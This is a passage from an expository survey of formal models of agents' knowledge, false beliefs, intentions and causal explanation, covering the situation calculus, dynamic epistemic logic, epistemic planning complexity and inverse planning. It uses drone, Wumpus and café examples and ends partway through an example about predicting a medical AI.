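Khan and Lespérance assume that all agents see all actions, so in the bank example the customer, awkwardly, sees the thief peek at the PIN, steal the card and withdraw the money. One of their reasons for studying causal knowledge is that an agent may want to prevent others from finding out who caused something. Because agents can't act unseen in their framework, an agent can do this only by keeping others ignorant of relevant facts, such as whether a block was fragile. They leave partly observable actions to future work.

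They also assume that knowledge is always true, which excludes deception. A controller can tell the drone about a storm only if it knows there is one, so it cannot report a storm that doesn't exist. Letting speakers say things they don't know would not help. A warning would then be possible under a clear sky too, so hearers who understood the rule would learn nothing about the weather from it.

### Hidden actions

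Kelly and Pearce drop the assumption that all actions are public. They add a function Obs(agent, c, s), which gives the set of things the agent observes when the actions c occur in s. If the set is empty, the actions are hidden from that agent. The agent's view is the sequence of its observations so far, leaving out the empty ones. They then prove that their axioms make K(agent, s′, s) hold exactly when:

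- every action in s′ was possible when it occurred,
- the agent has the same view in s′ as in s, and
- at the start of s, the agent considered the start of s′ possible.

An agent's view has no placeholders for hidden actions, so the agent must allow for any number of them. It therefore knows a fact only if the fact could not have become false without the agent noticing.

A modeller can describe many kinds of secrecy by changing Obs. If every agent observes every action and the results of its own sensing, the account is equivalent to the standard public one. In another of Kelly and Pearce's examples, an agent sees a light come on but not who switched it on. If two people could have done it, the agent knows that someone's action caused the light to come on, but not whose.

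The main example has two hunters, Ann and Bob, looking for a monster called a Wumpus in a dungeon. The Wumpus never moves. It causes a stench in every adjacent room, and if shot, it screams loudly enough for everyone in the dungeon to hear. The hunters see each other's actions when they are in the same room and hear movements and alerts from adjacent rooms. Both start in room 1, which has no stench. The Wumpus is in room 5, but the hunters don't know this. Rooms 2 and 4 are each adjacent to both room 1 and room 5.

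| Time | Action | Ann observes | Ann then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob moves to room 2 | Bob's move | Bob is in room 2 |
| 1 | Bob gives an alert | an alert from an adjacent room | room 2 has a stench |
| 2 | Ann moves to room 4 | her move and a stench | the Wumpus is in room 5 |
| 3 | Ann shoots into room 5 | her shot and a scream | the Wumpus is dead, and Bob knows it |

A hunter can give an alert only in a room with a stench. Ann can't tell from the sound who gave the alert, but she already knows that Bob is in room 2, so she can work out where the stench is.

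Ann also loses some knowledge. While she is in room 1, she would hear Bob's footsteps if he left room 2. Kelly and Pearce calculate the exact condition under which "Bob is in room 2" cannot become false without Ann noticing, which is that Bob is in room 2 and Ann is there or in an adjacent room. Room 4 is not adjacent to room 2, so when Ann moves to room 4 she no longer knows where Bob is, even though he has not moved.

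The last row contains a second-order attitude. Even though Ann no longer knows where Bob is, the scream reaches every room, so he has heard it in every situation she considers possible.

Kelly and Pearce do not analyse causes, but the definition of actual cause can be applied to their example. Ann's shot is the primary cause of her knowing that Bob knows the Wumpus is dead. Her move to room 4 is an indirect cause, because she can shoot only into an adjacent room. Oddly, Bob's alert is not a cause, even though it helped Ann work out where to shoot, because the rules let a hunter shoot without knowing what is in the target room. The thief, by contrast, could not withdraw money without knowing the PIN. The definition finds knowledge that made an action possible but misses knowledge that only gave the agent a reason to act.

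Combining the two accounts would also take some work. Khan and Lespérance identify each action by its time, which works because all the situations an agent considers possible contain the same number of actions. With hidden actions, that number can vary, so "the action at time 2" may be a different event in each situation. An agent might know that an alert caused its knowledge without knowing the alert's time.

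Hidden actions also make the reasoning harder, because checking every possible sequence of unseen actions directly would require second-order logic. Kelly and Pearce instead calculate the condition under which a fact would stay true after one unseen action, then after two, and so on until the condition stops changing. For Bob's location, this takes two rounds. The calculation always finishes if the domain is finite, but in some infinite domains it never does. It adds no computation if every agent observes something whenever an action occurs. They report checking a preliminary Prolog implementation on several simple domains, including some of the Wumpus queries.

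This remedy keeps the other assumption. Kelly and Pearce prove that if K is reflexive at the start, it stays reflexive, so hidden actions can make an agent ignorant but not mistaken.

### Event models and false belief

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket. In Kelly and Pearce's account, Sally does not know where the marble is, because she cannot rule out that somebody moved it while she was away. Her knowledge therefore gives no reason to expect her to look in the basket.

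Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) can represent her mistake. It describes a state of information as a set of worlds with arrows between them. An agent's arrows from a world lead to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. DEL describes an action similarly, with an event model, which is a set of events with arrows from each event to the events an agent thinks may be taking place. As *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) sets out, each event has a precondition, which determines where it can happen, and postconditions, which determine how it changes the facts.

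To update the worlds with an event model:

1. Make a new world (w, e) for every world w and event e such that w satisfies e's precondition.
2. Change the facts in (w, e) according to e's postconditions.
3. Give an agent an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when it had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f.

Sally's case starts with a single world w, where the marble is in the basket. Both girls' arrows lead from w back to w. The event model has two events. In "move", Anne transfers the marble from the basket to the box, and in "nothing", nothing happens. Anne can tell the events apart, so each of her arrows leads from an event back to itself. Both of Sally's arrows lead to "nothing", because even when Anne moves the marble, Sally thinks nothing is happening.

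The update produces the actual world, (w, move), where the marble is in the box, and a second world, (w, nothing), where it is still in the basket. Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to (w, nothing), so she believes that the marble is in the basket. Anne's arrow from the actual world leads back to itself, and Sally's arrow from there leads to (w, nothing), so Anne correctly believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

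Sally has no arrow from the actual world to itself, so her arrows are not reflexive and represent belief rather than knowledge. If she had arrows from "move" to both events, she would be unsure where the marble was, as in Kelly and Pearce's account.

After Anne moved the marble out of the basket, Sally still believed it was there. The effect "Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and it is not" was false before the move and true after it. By the test for a primary cause, the move caused Sally's false belief, so one agent can make another's belief false by changing the facts and not the belief itself.

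A third event gives Anne a false belief about Sally. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the keyhole:

| Event | What happens | Sally thinks it is | Anne thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| watched move | Anne moves the marble while Sally secretly watches | watched move | move |
| move | Anne moves the marble unseen | nothing | move |
| nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

If the actual event is "watched move", Sally believes the marble is in the box. Anne thinks the event was "move", in which Sally noticed nothing, so Anne wrongly believes that Sally still thinks it is in the basket. Sally correctly believes that Anne believes this.

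The extra event is necessary because an event model has to contain every view that any agent might have of the action, including views about views. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) explains that this can make event models complex to specify directly, and that researchers have developed several higher-level languages for describing actions instead.

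Event models can also represent lies. Suppose the controller knows there is a storm but announces that the north is clear. The drone's arrow leads from this lie to an honest announcement, whose precondition is a clear northern sky. If the drone previously considered a clear sky possible, it now believes the sky is clear.

The update fails if the drone had already ruled out a clear sky. No world it considers possible satisfies the precondition of an honest announcement, so it is left with no arrows. It then believes every statement, because there is no world left in which a statement could be false. The same thing happens to Sally when she opens the basket and finds it empty. To recover from a mistake, an agent needs a way to revise its beliefs, for example by ranking worlds by plausibility and falling back on the most plausible one that fits the new evidence.

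DEL has a counterpart to regression, which the definition of actual cause relies on. Write [e]P for "if e can happen, P is true afterwards". *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) includes an axiom for knowledge that amounts to:

[e]Know(a, P) ↔ (pre(e) → Know(a, [f]P) for every event f that a cannot tell apart from e)

An agent knows P after an event only if it knew beforehand that P would hold after every event it could not distinguish from that one. The same work gives an example in which one agent could read a letter but doesn't, and the other can't tell whether she has. If he knew at first that she didn't know what the letter said, he no longer knows this, so her opportunity to read it is enough to change his second-order knowledge.

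According to Khan and Lespérance, moving their account of causal knowledge to another logic would require machinery of this sort. Liu and Levesque work in the other direction in *Incorporating Action Models into the Situation Calculus*, adding event models to the situation calculus and proving that the logic of these models can be embedded in the extended calculus. This makes the situation calculus a plausible framework for combining actual causes with false beliefs.

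### The computational cost of nested beliefs

Working out who believes what after a known sequence of events takes a finite but sometimes large calculation. An event model with three events can triple the number of worlds, so ten such updates can turn one world into 59,049.

Planning is harder because the plan existence problem is undecidable in general. The problem is to determine whether any sequence of the available actions leads from an initial state to a goal, such as "the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is in the basket", and no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If a plan exists, a computer can find it by trying all sequences in order of length, but if none exists, the search may go on forever. Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, attribute the undecidability to the unbounded nesting of beliefs. Longer sequences can keep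 producing new differences in what one agent believes about another's beliefs about the first, so the search never runs out of new possibilities to check.

An unbounded search may never return the answer "no", which matters for security questions. For example, a bank might ask whether a thief could ever learn a PIN without the customer knowing that the thief knows it, and "no" is the answer that would reassure the bank.

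One way to restore decidability is to restrict the actions. In *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber consider actions that change only what agents know. If the preconditions also concern only physical facts, the problem is decidable, and the memory needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. Khan's inform action is outside this class because its precondition concerns what the speaker knows about the hearer's knowledge. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* shows that a further case, whose status was previously unknown, is undecidable. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, by Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), changes the axioms of the logic instead of restricting the form of the actions.

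In Feng and Lakemeyer's variant of the situation calculus, agents have theories of how actions work and can reason about one another's theories, but only to a fixed depth. Their regression method reduces questions about the future to questions about the initial situation without exceeding that depth. They show that planning is decidable under this limit and give an algorithm that finds the shortest plan.

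A simple count suggests that limiting depth helps by keeping the number of possible states finite. Suppose there are two agents and one fact, which is either true or false. Without beliefs, there are two possible states. At depth one, a state also specifies which of those two states each agent considers possible. There are four possible sets per agent, so there are at most 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. At depth two, each agent can consider any set of those 32 states possible, which gives at most 2 × 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁵ states, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. A search through these states must end, but it could take a very long time. Feng and Lakemeyer use regression rather than listing states, but decidability alone does not guarantee that a method is fast enough to use.

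People have built planners for the unrestricted problem even though it is undecidable. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) provides the official guideline for the epistemic planning track of a 2026 planning competition, and describes DEL as one of the best-known frameworks in the field. If a planner only has to find plans that exist, it may be tolerable that it can't always determine when there is no plan.

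A modeller who wants that guarantee has to choose the maximum depth in advance. Two levels are enough to express Khan's precondition for informing and Anne's mistake about what Sally believes. Sally's belief about that mistake requires three, and no finite limit covers every level of common knowledge.

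## What caused another agent to want something

After warning the drone about the storm, the controller asked it to take the southern waypoint. The warning gave the drone knowledge, and the request, if it worked, gave it an intention. An intention can have causes in the same sense as a broken block or a known PIN only if the logic has a formula for the intention that can be false before an action and true afterwards.

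### Goals as sets of acceptable futures

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) provides such a formula, which relies on paths. A path is an infinite sequence of situations in which every action is possible when it occurs, so it represents one complete way the future could go. A goal is the set of all paths that satisfy it. For example, "reach the destination" is the set of all paths on which the drone is at the destination at some point. Because paths never end, a goal can also be something to maintain forever, such as staying out of storms.

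Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and level 0 is the most important. G(p, n, s) means that in situation s, path p satisfies the agent's goal at level n. Goals on the list may conflict with each other, and the agent may know that some of them are impossible. Its intentions have to be consistent and achievable as far as it knows, so they take some computing:

1. Start with every path that begins in a situation the agent considers possible.
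2. Keep only the paths that satisfy the goal at level 0. If there are none, skip this goal and keep all the paths.
3. Do the same with the goal at level 1, then level 2, and so on down the list.

The agent intends whatever is true on every path that remains at the end. If GR(p, n, s) means that p satisfies the goal at level n *and* begins in a situation the agent considers possible, then each step after the first is:

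G∩(p, n, s) ≡ GR(p, n, s) ∧ G∩(p, n−1, s) if at least one path meets both conditions, and G∩(p, n, s) ≡ G∩(p, n−1, s) otherwise.

In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to always be rich (level 0), to get a PhD at some point (level 1), and to always be happy (level 2). She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with each of the other goals, so she intends to be rich and happy. The PhD goal is inactive, meaning it stays on her list but doesn't affect what she does.

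Now suppose she learns that she can't always be rich. No realistic path satisfies that goal at level 0, so she skips it. The PhD now passes at level 1, and happiness fails at level 2 because it conflicts with the PhD. Learning this one fact therefore adds the PhD to her intentions and removes wealth and happiness.

The definition also counts some things as intentions that most people would not. If an agent knows that the sun will rise tomorrow, the sun rises on every remaining path, so the agent "intends" the sunrise. Khan and Lespérance therefore distinguish *primary* intentions, which come from a single active goal on the list. At the start of the example, the agent has a primary intention to be rich and another to be happy, but no primary intention to be both.

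### What the request changed

Khan gives each agent its own list of goals and adds an action that lets one agent ask another to adopt a goal. The requested goal goes to the top of the hearer's list, and the other goals move down.

The drone starts with two goals. The more important one is to reach the destination, and the other is to pass the northern waypoint on the way. All the routes are one-way. The history has seven actions:

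| Time | Action | Does the drone intend to go north afterwards? | Routes the drone thinks it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start) | yes | north or south |
| 0 | drone takes off | yes | north or south |
| 1 | controller warns drone of the northern storm | no | south |
| 2 | controller asks drone to visit the southern waypoint | no | south |
| 3 | controller warns a second drone | no | south |
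| 4 | controller sends the second drone a request | no | south |
| 5 | drone flies to the southern waypoint | no | (already there) |
| 6 | drone flies to the destination | no | (arrived) |

In *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, Rostamigiv and Khan (2023) conclude that only the request at time 2 caused the first drone to intend to visit the southern waypoint. The request to the second drone was not a cause because it did not change the first drone's intentions.

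The last column of the table suggests a problem with this answer. After the warning at time 1, every path on which the drone reaches its destination goes through the southern waypoint, because a drone cannot fly into a storm it knows about. The drone intends whatever is true on all the remaining paths, so it already intends to visit the southern waypoint before the request. Read literally, the definitions make the warning the cause of this intention, not the request.

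Adding a third, open route to the east would repair the example. After the warning, the drone could still go east or south, so it would intend neither in particular. The controller's request would then be the only cause of the drone's intention to go south, as Rostamigiv and Khan claim. Another possible repair is to count only primary intentions. The goal of reaching the destination does not in itself involve the southern waypoint, so the drone would seem to gain a primary intention to go there only when the controller asks. However, this second repair creates a problem when we ask about the controller's reasons.

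### Why the drone gave up the northern route

Rostamigiv and Khan also note that the drone no longer intends to pass the northern waypoint, because it knows about the storm. They do not trace the causes of this change, but the definition of actual cause applies to it directly. The effect is "the drone does not intend to go north", which is false at the start and true at the end.

1. The effect becomes true at time 1. The warning rules out every path through the northern waypoint, so the drone skips that goal. The warning is the primary cause.
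2. The controller could have given this warning from the start, so the search ends here, as it did for the drone's knowledge of the storm. The take-off is not a cause, since a warning on the ground would have worked just as well.
3. The request comes after the drone has given up the northern route, so it is not a cause either.

This is another case of preemption. Without the warning, the request would have removed the same intention a moment later, since a drone that visits the southern waypoint can't also visit the northern one, so the but-for test doesn't identify the warning as a cause. If the controller had made the request first, the request would have been the cause and the warning would have come too late.

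The order of the two messages matters for more than assigning credit, because they affect the drone differently. A request outranks the northern goal but leaves it achievable. If the drone dropped the requested goal before leaving the base, it would go back to intending the northern route. After a warning, dropping the requested goal would not restore that intention, because the northern route is still closed. To predict what the drone will do when the controller cancels its request, an observer has to know whether the drone also heard about the storm.

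### From an action to the reason behind it

What causes an agent's intention does not necessarily cause the agent's action. The drone could have flown south without any request, so the request is not part of the causal chain that put the drone at the southern waypoint. Similarly, Bob's alert in the dungeon gave Ann a reason to shoot but did not cause the shot.

Khan fills the gap with a definition of explanation. Slightly simplified, action a at time t **explains** φ in situation s if and only if at least one of these holds:

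- a at time t is a cause of φ in s.
- Some other action a′ explains φ in s, the agent of a′ had the intention ψ behind performing a′, and a at time t is a cause of that agent's intending ψ when it performed a′.

The intention ψ comes from the separate intention-recognition module.

Suppose we ask why the drone visited the southern waypoint. The flight at time 5 caused the visit, so it explains the visit under the first rule. If the module reports that the drone made this flight because it intended to visit the southern waypoint, the second rule applies, and whatever caused that intention also explains the visit. On Rostamigiv and Khan's account, the request at time 2 caused the intention. The take-off at time 0 also explains the visit, since the drone could not have flown anywhere without it.

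### The controller's own reasons

If the explanation is "because the controller asked", we can then ask why the controller asked. We can use the second rule to answer this too, because it applies to any action that explains the effect, whoever performed it.

Rostamigiv and Khan give the controller no goals at the start, so it needs some for this purpose. Suppose it wants the drone to reach the destination and to stay out of storms. It knows that the south is clear but not whether there is a storm in the north. It checks the radar at time 0, the drone takes off at time 1, the controller asks it to visit the southern waypoint at time 2 without giving a reason, and the drone flies there at time 3. The explanation of the visit then runs backwards:

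1. The flight caused the visit.
2. The drone flew there because it intended to visit the southern waypoint, and the request caused this intention.
3. The controller made the request because it intended the drone to go south, and the radar check caused *this* intention.

The third step follows from the definition of intention. Before the check, the controller considers it possible that the northern sky is clear, so the drone safely goes north on some of the remaining paths. The check removes those paths, and the drone goes south on all the rest. The radar check therefore explains the drone's route, even though the drone never learned about the storm.

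The controller's intention in step 3 is not primary, because it follows only from two goals combined. Counting only primary intentions was one way to save the claim about the request, but then the radar check no longer explains anything. Adding a third route to Khan's example avoids this problem, so it seems the better fix.

The chain also stops at any commitment that already held at the start of the history, because the definition covers only effects that were false then. The controller wanted to keep the drone out of storms from the start, so the definition gives no cause for that intention. If the modeller started the history earlier, with a manager asking the controller to keep drones out of storms, the manager's request would be an indirect cause of the intention and would also explain the drone's route.

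Rostamigiv and Khan also leave out maintenance causes, which preserve an existing intention. They compute only achievement causes, so if the drone is about to abandon its mission and the controller persuades it to continue, the conversation does not count as a cause of the drone's intention to reach the destination. They expect that adding maintenance causes would give finer explanations.

### Which intention was behind the action

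The definition of explanation depends heavily on the module that recognises intentions. When the drone flew to the southern waypoint, it intended both to visit that waypoint and to reach its destination. If the module reports the intention to visit the waypoint, the request explains the visit. If it reports the intention to reach the destination, it is also correct, but the chain stops without reaching the request, because the drone had that intention from the start and nothing in the history caused it.

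*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) offers a way to estimate intentions from observed behaviour. It represents the agent's behaviour as a graph of states, with probabilities for each action and the state that follows it. A desire is a particular action in a particular set of states, such as landing at the destination. The strength of the agent's intention in state s is the probability that it goes on to fulfil the desire:

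Each path from s to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire contributes P(path) × P(the agent fulfils the desire there). I(s) is the sum of these products over all such paths.

There may be infinitely many such paths, so the algorithm stops following a path once its probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that this number mixes up how much an agent wants something with how easily it can get it. Suppose one drone heads for the destination on 50% of flights and gets there on 90% of those attempts, while another heads there on 90% of flights and gets there on 50% of those attempts. Both have an intention of 0.45. Montese proposes comparing this number with the agent's *potential* intention, the highest value it could reach by choosing its actions for that purpose. Here the potentials are 0.9 and 0.5, so the first drone reaches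 50% of its potential and the second reaches 90%.

Montese and colleagues have applied policy graphs to data from real driving scenes, where the graphs can be used to answer questions such as why a car stopped. But connecting these graphs to Khan's definition would take more work. The modeller has to list the possible desires in advance and decide how high a probability counts as an intention. According to Montese, no method for explaining agents yet deals with how an agent reasons about several intentions at once. Khan's drone reasons this way when it moves down its list.

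When an agent is a program that stores its own beliefs and goals, an observer may not have to guess them. Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* studies such programs, called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Two participants may disagree about the beliefs, plans and outside events that led to an action. They reveal their records step by step until they find where the records differ. The method requires access to honest records, so it would not help a bank understand a thief. MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues instead define intention within a causal model, based on an agent's reasons for its decision.

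### Agents that always obey

Khan's drones adopt any goal that anyone requests, except that, like any agent, they cannot intend what they know to be impossible. A drone that knows about the storm would not come to intend the northern route, even if the controller asked for it. Rostamigiv and Khan describe the drones as "extremely cooperative" and present this as a simplification. Because a drone cannot refuse a request for something it thinks it can do, the model is a poor fit for rivals or for people with plans of their own.

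The older framework offers a partial solution because it lets an agent adopt a goal at any level of its list. Suppose the drone ranks the requested goal below its goal of going north, and an eastern route is also open. A request alone now changes nothing, because the northern goal outranks it. A warning alone leaves the drone free to go east or south. With both, the drone skips the northern goal and intends to go south.

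This changes the causes. If the warning comes first, the request is the primary cause of the intention to go south, and the warning is an indirect cause, because without it the request would not have had this effect. If the request comes first, the warning is the primary cause and the request is the indirect one. In either order, the explanation for the drone going south includes both the storm and the controller's request, which is closer to what most people would say than the request alone.

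There is still no rule for where a request goes on the list. A real agent might rank a request by who made it, what fulfilling it would take, and whether the speaker has been reliable. Without such a rule, an observer can't tell a drone that ranks the controller's requests low from one that never received them.

### Causes that do not help anyone understand

Under Khan's definition, the take-off counts as an explanation of why the drone visited the southern waypoint. This is technically correct, but it would not satisfy anyone who asked. The definition returns every action that qualifies, without ranking them.

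Davies and Esfandiari draw on social science to argue that good explanations are contrastive and selective. A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, such as why a robot took route A instead of the expected route B. Rostamigiv and Khan ask why the drone went south rather than taking its usual route, but their definition doesn't refer to the alternative. The analysis of the abandoned intention fits the question better, because it identifies the warning as the reason the drone did not take its usual route and leaves out the take-off.

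An explanation that selects only a few causes can leave out too much. Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* reports survey evidence that explanations of a BDI agent's behaviour are too short if they give only one factor. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", which describe what the agent cares about. A list of past actions contains no valuings, but the agent's ranked goals could supply some.

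The belief-attribution study by Ying and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on how people select causes. The causal score that best predicted participants' rankings combines three probabilities: that the player would have acted differently without the belief (necessity), that the player would have acted the same way with it (sufficiency), and that the player held the belief at all (normality). All three are conditional on what had happened before the player's beliefs last changed.

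The score is [(1 − normality) × necessity]^α × [normality × sufficiency]^β, where α and β are fitted weights. If both weights are 1 and "the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" has normality 0.4, necessity 0.8 and sufficiency 0.9, its score is 0.48 × 0.36, or about 0.17. If the player has just looked into box 2 and found it empty, "the player believes that box 2 is empty" has normality 1, so its score is 0 no matter how necessary the belief was.

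A score like this might also rank Khan's explanations, although Ying and colleagues designed it for beliefs, not actions. We can ignore the warning and suppose that drones take off on 99% of missions and go south on 10% of those, always because the controller asked. The take-off was necessary for the visit, but it scores only 0.01 × 0.099, or about 0.001. The request scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, about 90 times higher.

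The experiment used six maps with three versions of each, or 18 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 21. In many of them the player had false beliefs or changed plans after finding an empty box. The researchers asked participants which description they would most likely give and which felt most natural "when you see the player's actions", but did not ask for explanations. Participants still favoured causally relevant beliefs, which suggests that the preference is not limited to answering "why" questions, though the mention of actions may have encouraged it.

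When the participants were split into two halves, the halves' average rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The causal score's correlation with the participants' rankings was 0.81, so it missed some of what people agreed on. Adding truth and informativeness raised the correlation only to 0.82. In one scenario, the player went to box 3, and the model gave a low score to the statement that the player thought a red key was in box 2 or box 3. A rational player who believed this would have checked box 2 first because it was closer. The participants did not rank the statement low. They may have allowed for a player who doesn't always take the shortest route, or they may have read the "or" differently.

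The results do not settle why people prefer these beliefs. The rival model, which combined truth with informativeness, correlated at 0.81 with the causal model. Both models ranked the participants' favourite statement first in most scenarios and differed mainly in how they ordered the other two. The rival's correlation with the participants' rankings fell from 0.68 to 0.54 when the researchers assumed a listener who could not see the map, so its performance depends on who people imagine they are talking to.

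For Khan's purposes, the largest gap is that the study covered only beliefs. The player's goal was always to reach the treasure, and the model took this as known. Ying and colleagues did not test whether people choose among desires in the same way.

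## Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

Khan's explanations rely on a black-box module that reports the intention behind an action. One way to build such a module is to model how beliefs and goals lead to choices, and then work backwards from an observed choice to the beliefs and goals that could have produced it. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people understand each other's actions in roughly this way. The backward step uses Bayes' rule:

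P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior probability of each combination of belief and goal by the probability that the combination would lead to the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Ben and the two cafés

Ben goes to café B, and an observer wants to know why. Ben wants either café A or café B, and he believes either that A is open or that it is closed. Each goal and each belief has probability 0.5, and his belief is independent of his goal. If he wants A and thinks it is open, he goes to B with probability 0.1. Otherwise he goes to B with probability 0.9, because he either wants B or thinks A is closed.

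| Ben wants | Ben thinks A is | Prior | P(goes to B) | Product | Probability after he goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| A | closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| B | open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
| B | closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each one by 0.7 gives the last column. The probability that Ben wants B has risen from 0.5 to 0.64, and so has the probability that he thinks A is closed.

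After seeing Ben go to B, the observer can no longer treat his belief and his goal as independent. If a friend mentions that Ben wants A, the probability that he thinks A is closed rises to 0.9, since he would otherwise have gone to A. If the friend says that he wants B, the probability returns to 0.5, because that goal already explains the visit.

Watching Ben for longer barely helps. If he goes to B again the next day with the same belief and goal, the probability that he wants B rises only to 0.66. More visits can't raise it above two-thirds, because three of the four combinations predict the same behaviour and Ben wants B in two of them. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, which occurs when different values of what we want to know would produce the same data, so collecting more of it doesn't help distinguish them.

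An intervention can. Suppose someone tells Ben that A is open, he believes it, and his goal doesn't change. If he wants A, he now goes there with probability 0.9, whatever he believed before. If he wants B, he still goes to B with probability 0.9. The odds that he wants B rather than A were 9 to 5 after his first visit, and his next choice changes them as follows:

- If he goes to B again, the odds become 81 to 5, so the probability that he wants B is 0.94.
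- If he switches to A, the odds become 1 to 5, so the probability that he wants A is 0.83.

His reaction is also evidence about his original belief. The probability that he thought A was closed on the first day is 0.83 if he switches but only 0.52 if he stays with B, since his goal then accounts for both visits.

Telling Ben that A was closed would not help the observer infer what he wanted, because he would then go to B with probability 0.9 regardless of his goal. If Ben had looked up A's opening hours himself instead of being told that A was open, his looking would be evidence that he wanted A, and the calculation would have to include it. If he took the news as a recommendation and went to A out of politeness, the observer would wrongly conclude that he had probably wanted A.

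### When the choice rule is also unknown

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that Ben usually goes to the café he wants if he thinks it is open. Many models of choice express this assumption with a softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best option. With two options whose utilities differ by Δ, it picks the better one with probability 0.9 when β × Δ is about 2.2. Choices between these two options reveal only the product β × Δ, so an agent that has a strong preference but chooses carelessly can look the same as one that has a weak preference but chooses carefully.

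If β can also be negative, the problem becomes much worse. Suppose Ben perversely goes to the café he doesn't want whenever he thinks both are open. He goes to B with probability 0.1 if he wants B and thinks A is open, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. The calculations above still work with the two goals swapped. If Ben hears that A is open and goes to B again, the probability that he wants A is now 0.94. The intervention separated his belief from his goal only because the observer already knew how he chooses.

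Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general impossibility result about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward function (a numerical description of what it wants) from its behaviour. An observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which is the agent's way of turning a reward function into behaviour.

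We cannot infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour alone. For any reward function, even the opposite of the true one, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because we can define the planner to match its behaviour there too.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the second part of the result concerns this response. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must be enough to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But several silly pairs are almost that short:

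- The agent wants nothing, and its planner ignores rewards and simply produces the behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner is perfectly rational.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner is perfectly *irrational*.

A sensible account of a person, with ordinary desires and a list of biases, has to generate the same behaviour as these three, so it can't be much shorter than they are and may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true pair from others that lead to high regret, meaning a large loss for someone who acts on the wrong reward function. They say we need "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. In the café example, the normative assumption is that Ben usually goes where he wants to go.

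One possible objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists could also invent a bizarre theory that makes all the same predictions as general relativity, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, discusses this comparison. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. For preferences, whether it matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Someone who only wants to predict where Ben will eat can use either version of Ben, but someone who wants to buy him lunch at the café he likes needs to know which version is right.

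Another reply is that human observers assume that other people mostly get what they want in simple situations, and this weak assumption is enough to exclude the perverse Ben. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni found evidence that people rely on something like it. When explanations of a person's behaviour differed in what the person liked, participants seemed to judge them by how simple they were and how rational they made the behaviour look. When the explanations differed in what the person knew, only how rational they made the behaviour look seemed to matter. These results do not show that the assumption is correct, and it is likely to fail where it matters most, such as for a gambler who keeps returning to the casino and wishes he could stop.

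An observer could also look beyond behaviour and inspect the planner's mechanism. Two planners that produce the same behaviour may work differently inside, and the observer might find one part that stores goals and another that searches for ways to achieve them. This seems to me the most promising way around the result, but it still requires assumptions, because someone has to decide which part counts as the goal and whether the rest of the system pursues or avoids it.

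### Bounds on what behaviour can predict

Even if we know that an agent is rational and what it wants, we may still be unable to determine its beliefs, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that an observer can see the utility it obtains. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. The observer wants to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

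Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many healthy patients as possible. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the training environment, the AI and the observer both see these results:

| | Good blood pressure, healthy | Good blood pressure, ill | Poor blood pressure, healthy | Poor blood pressure, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
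| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The hospital then gives every patient a second drug, which guarantees good blood pressure. Treatment 1 may not be the best choice now, even though every patient with good blood pressure who had received it was healthy. Those patients had good blood pressure for other reasons, such as being fit, and the drug may help other patients much less.

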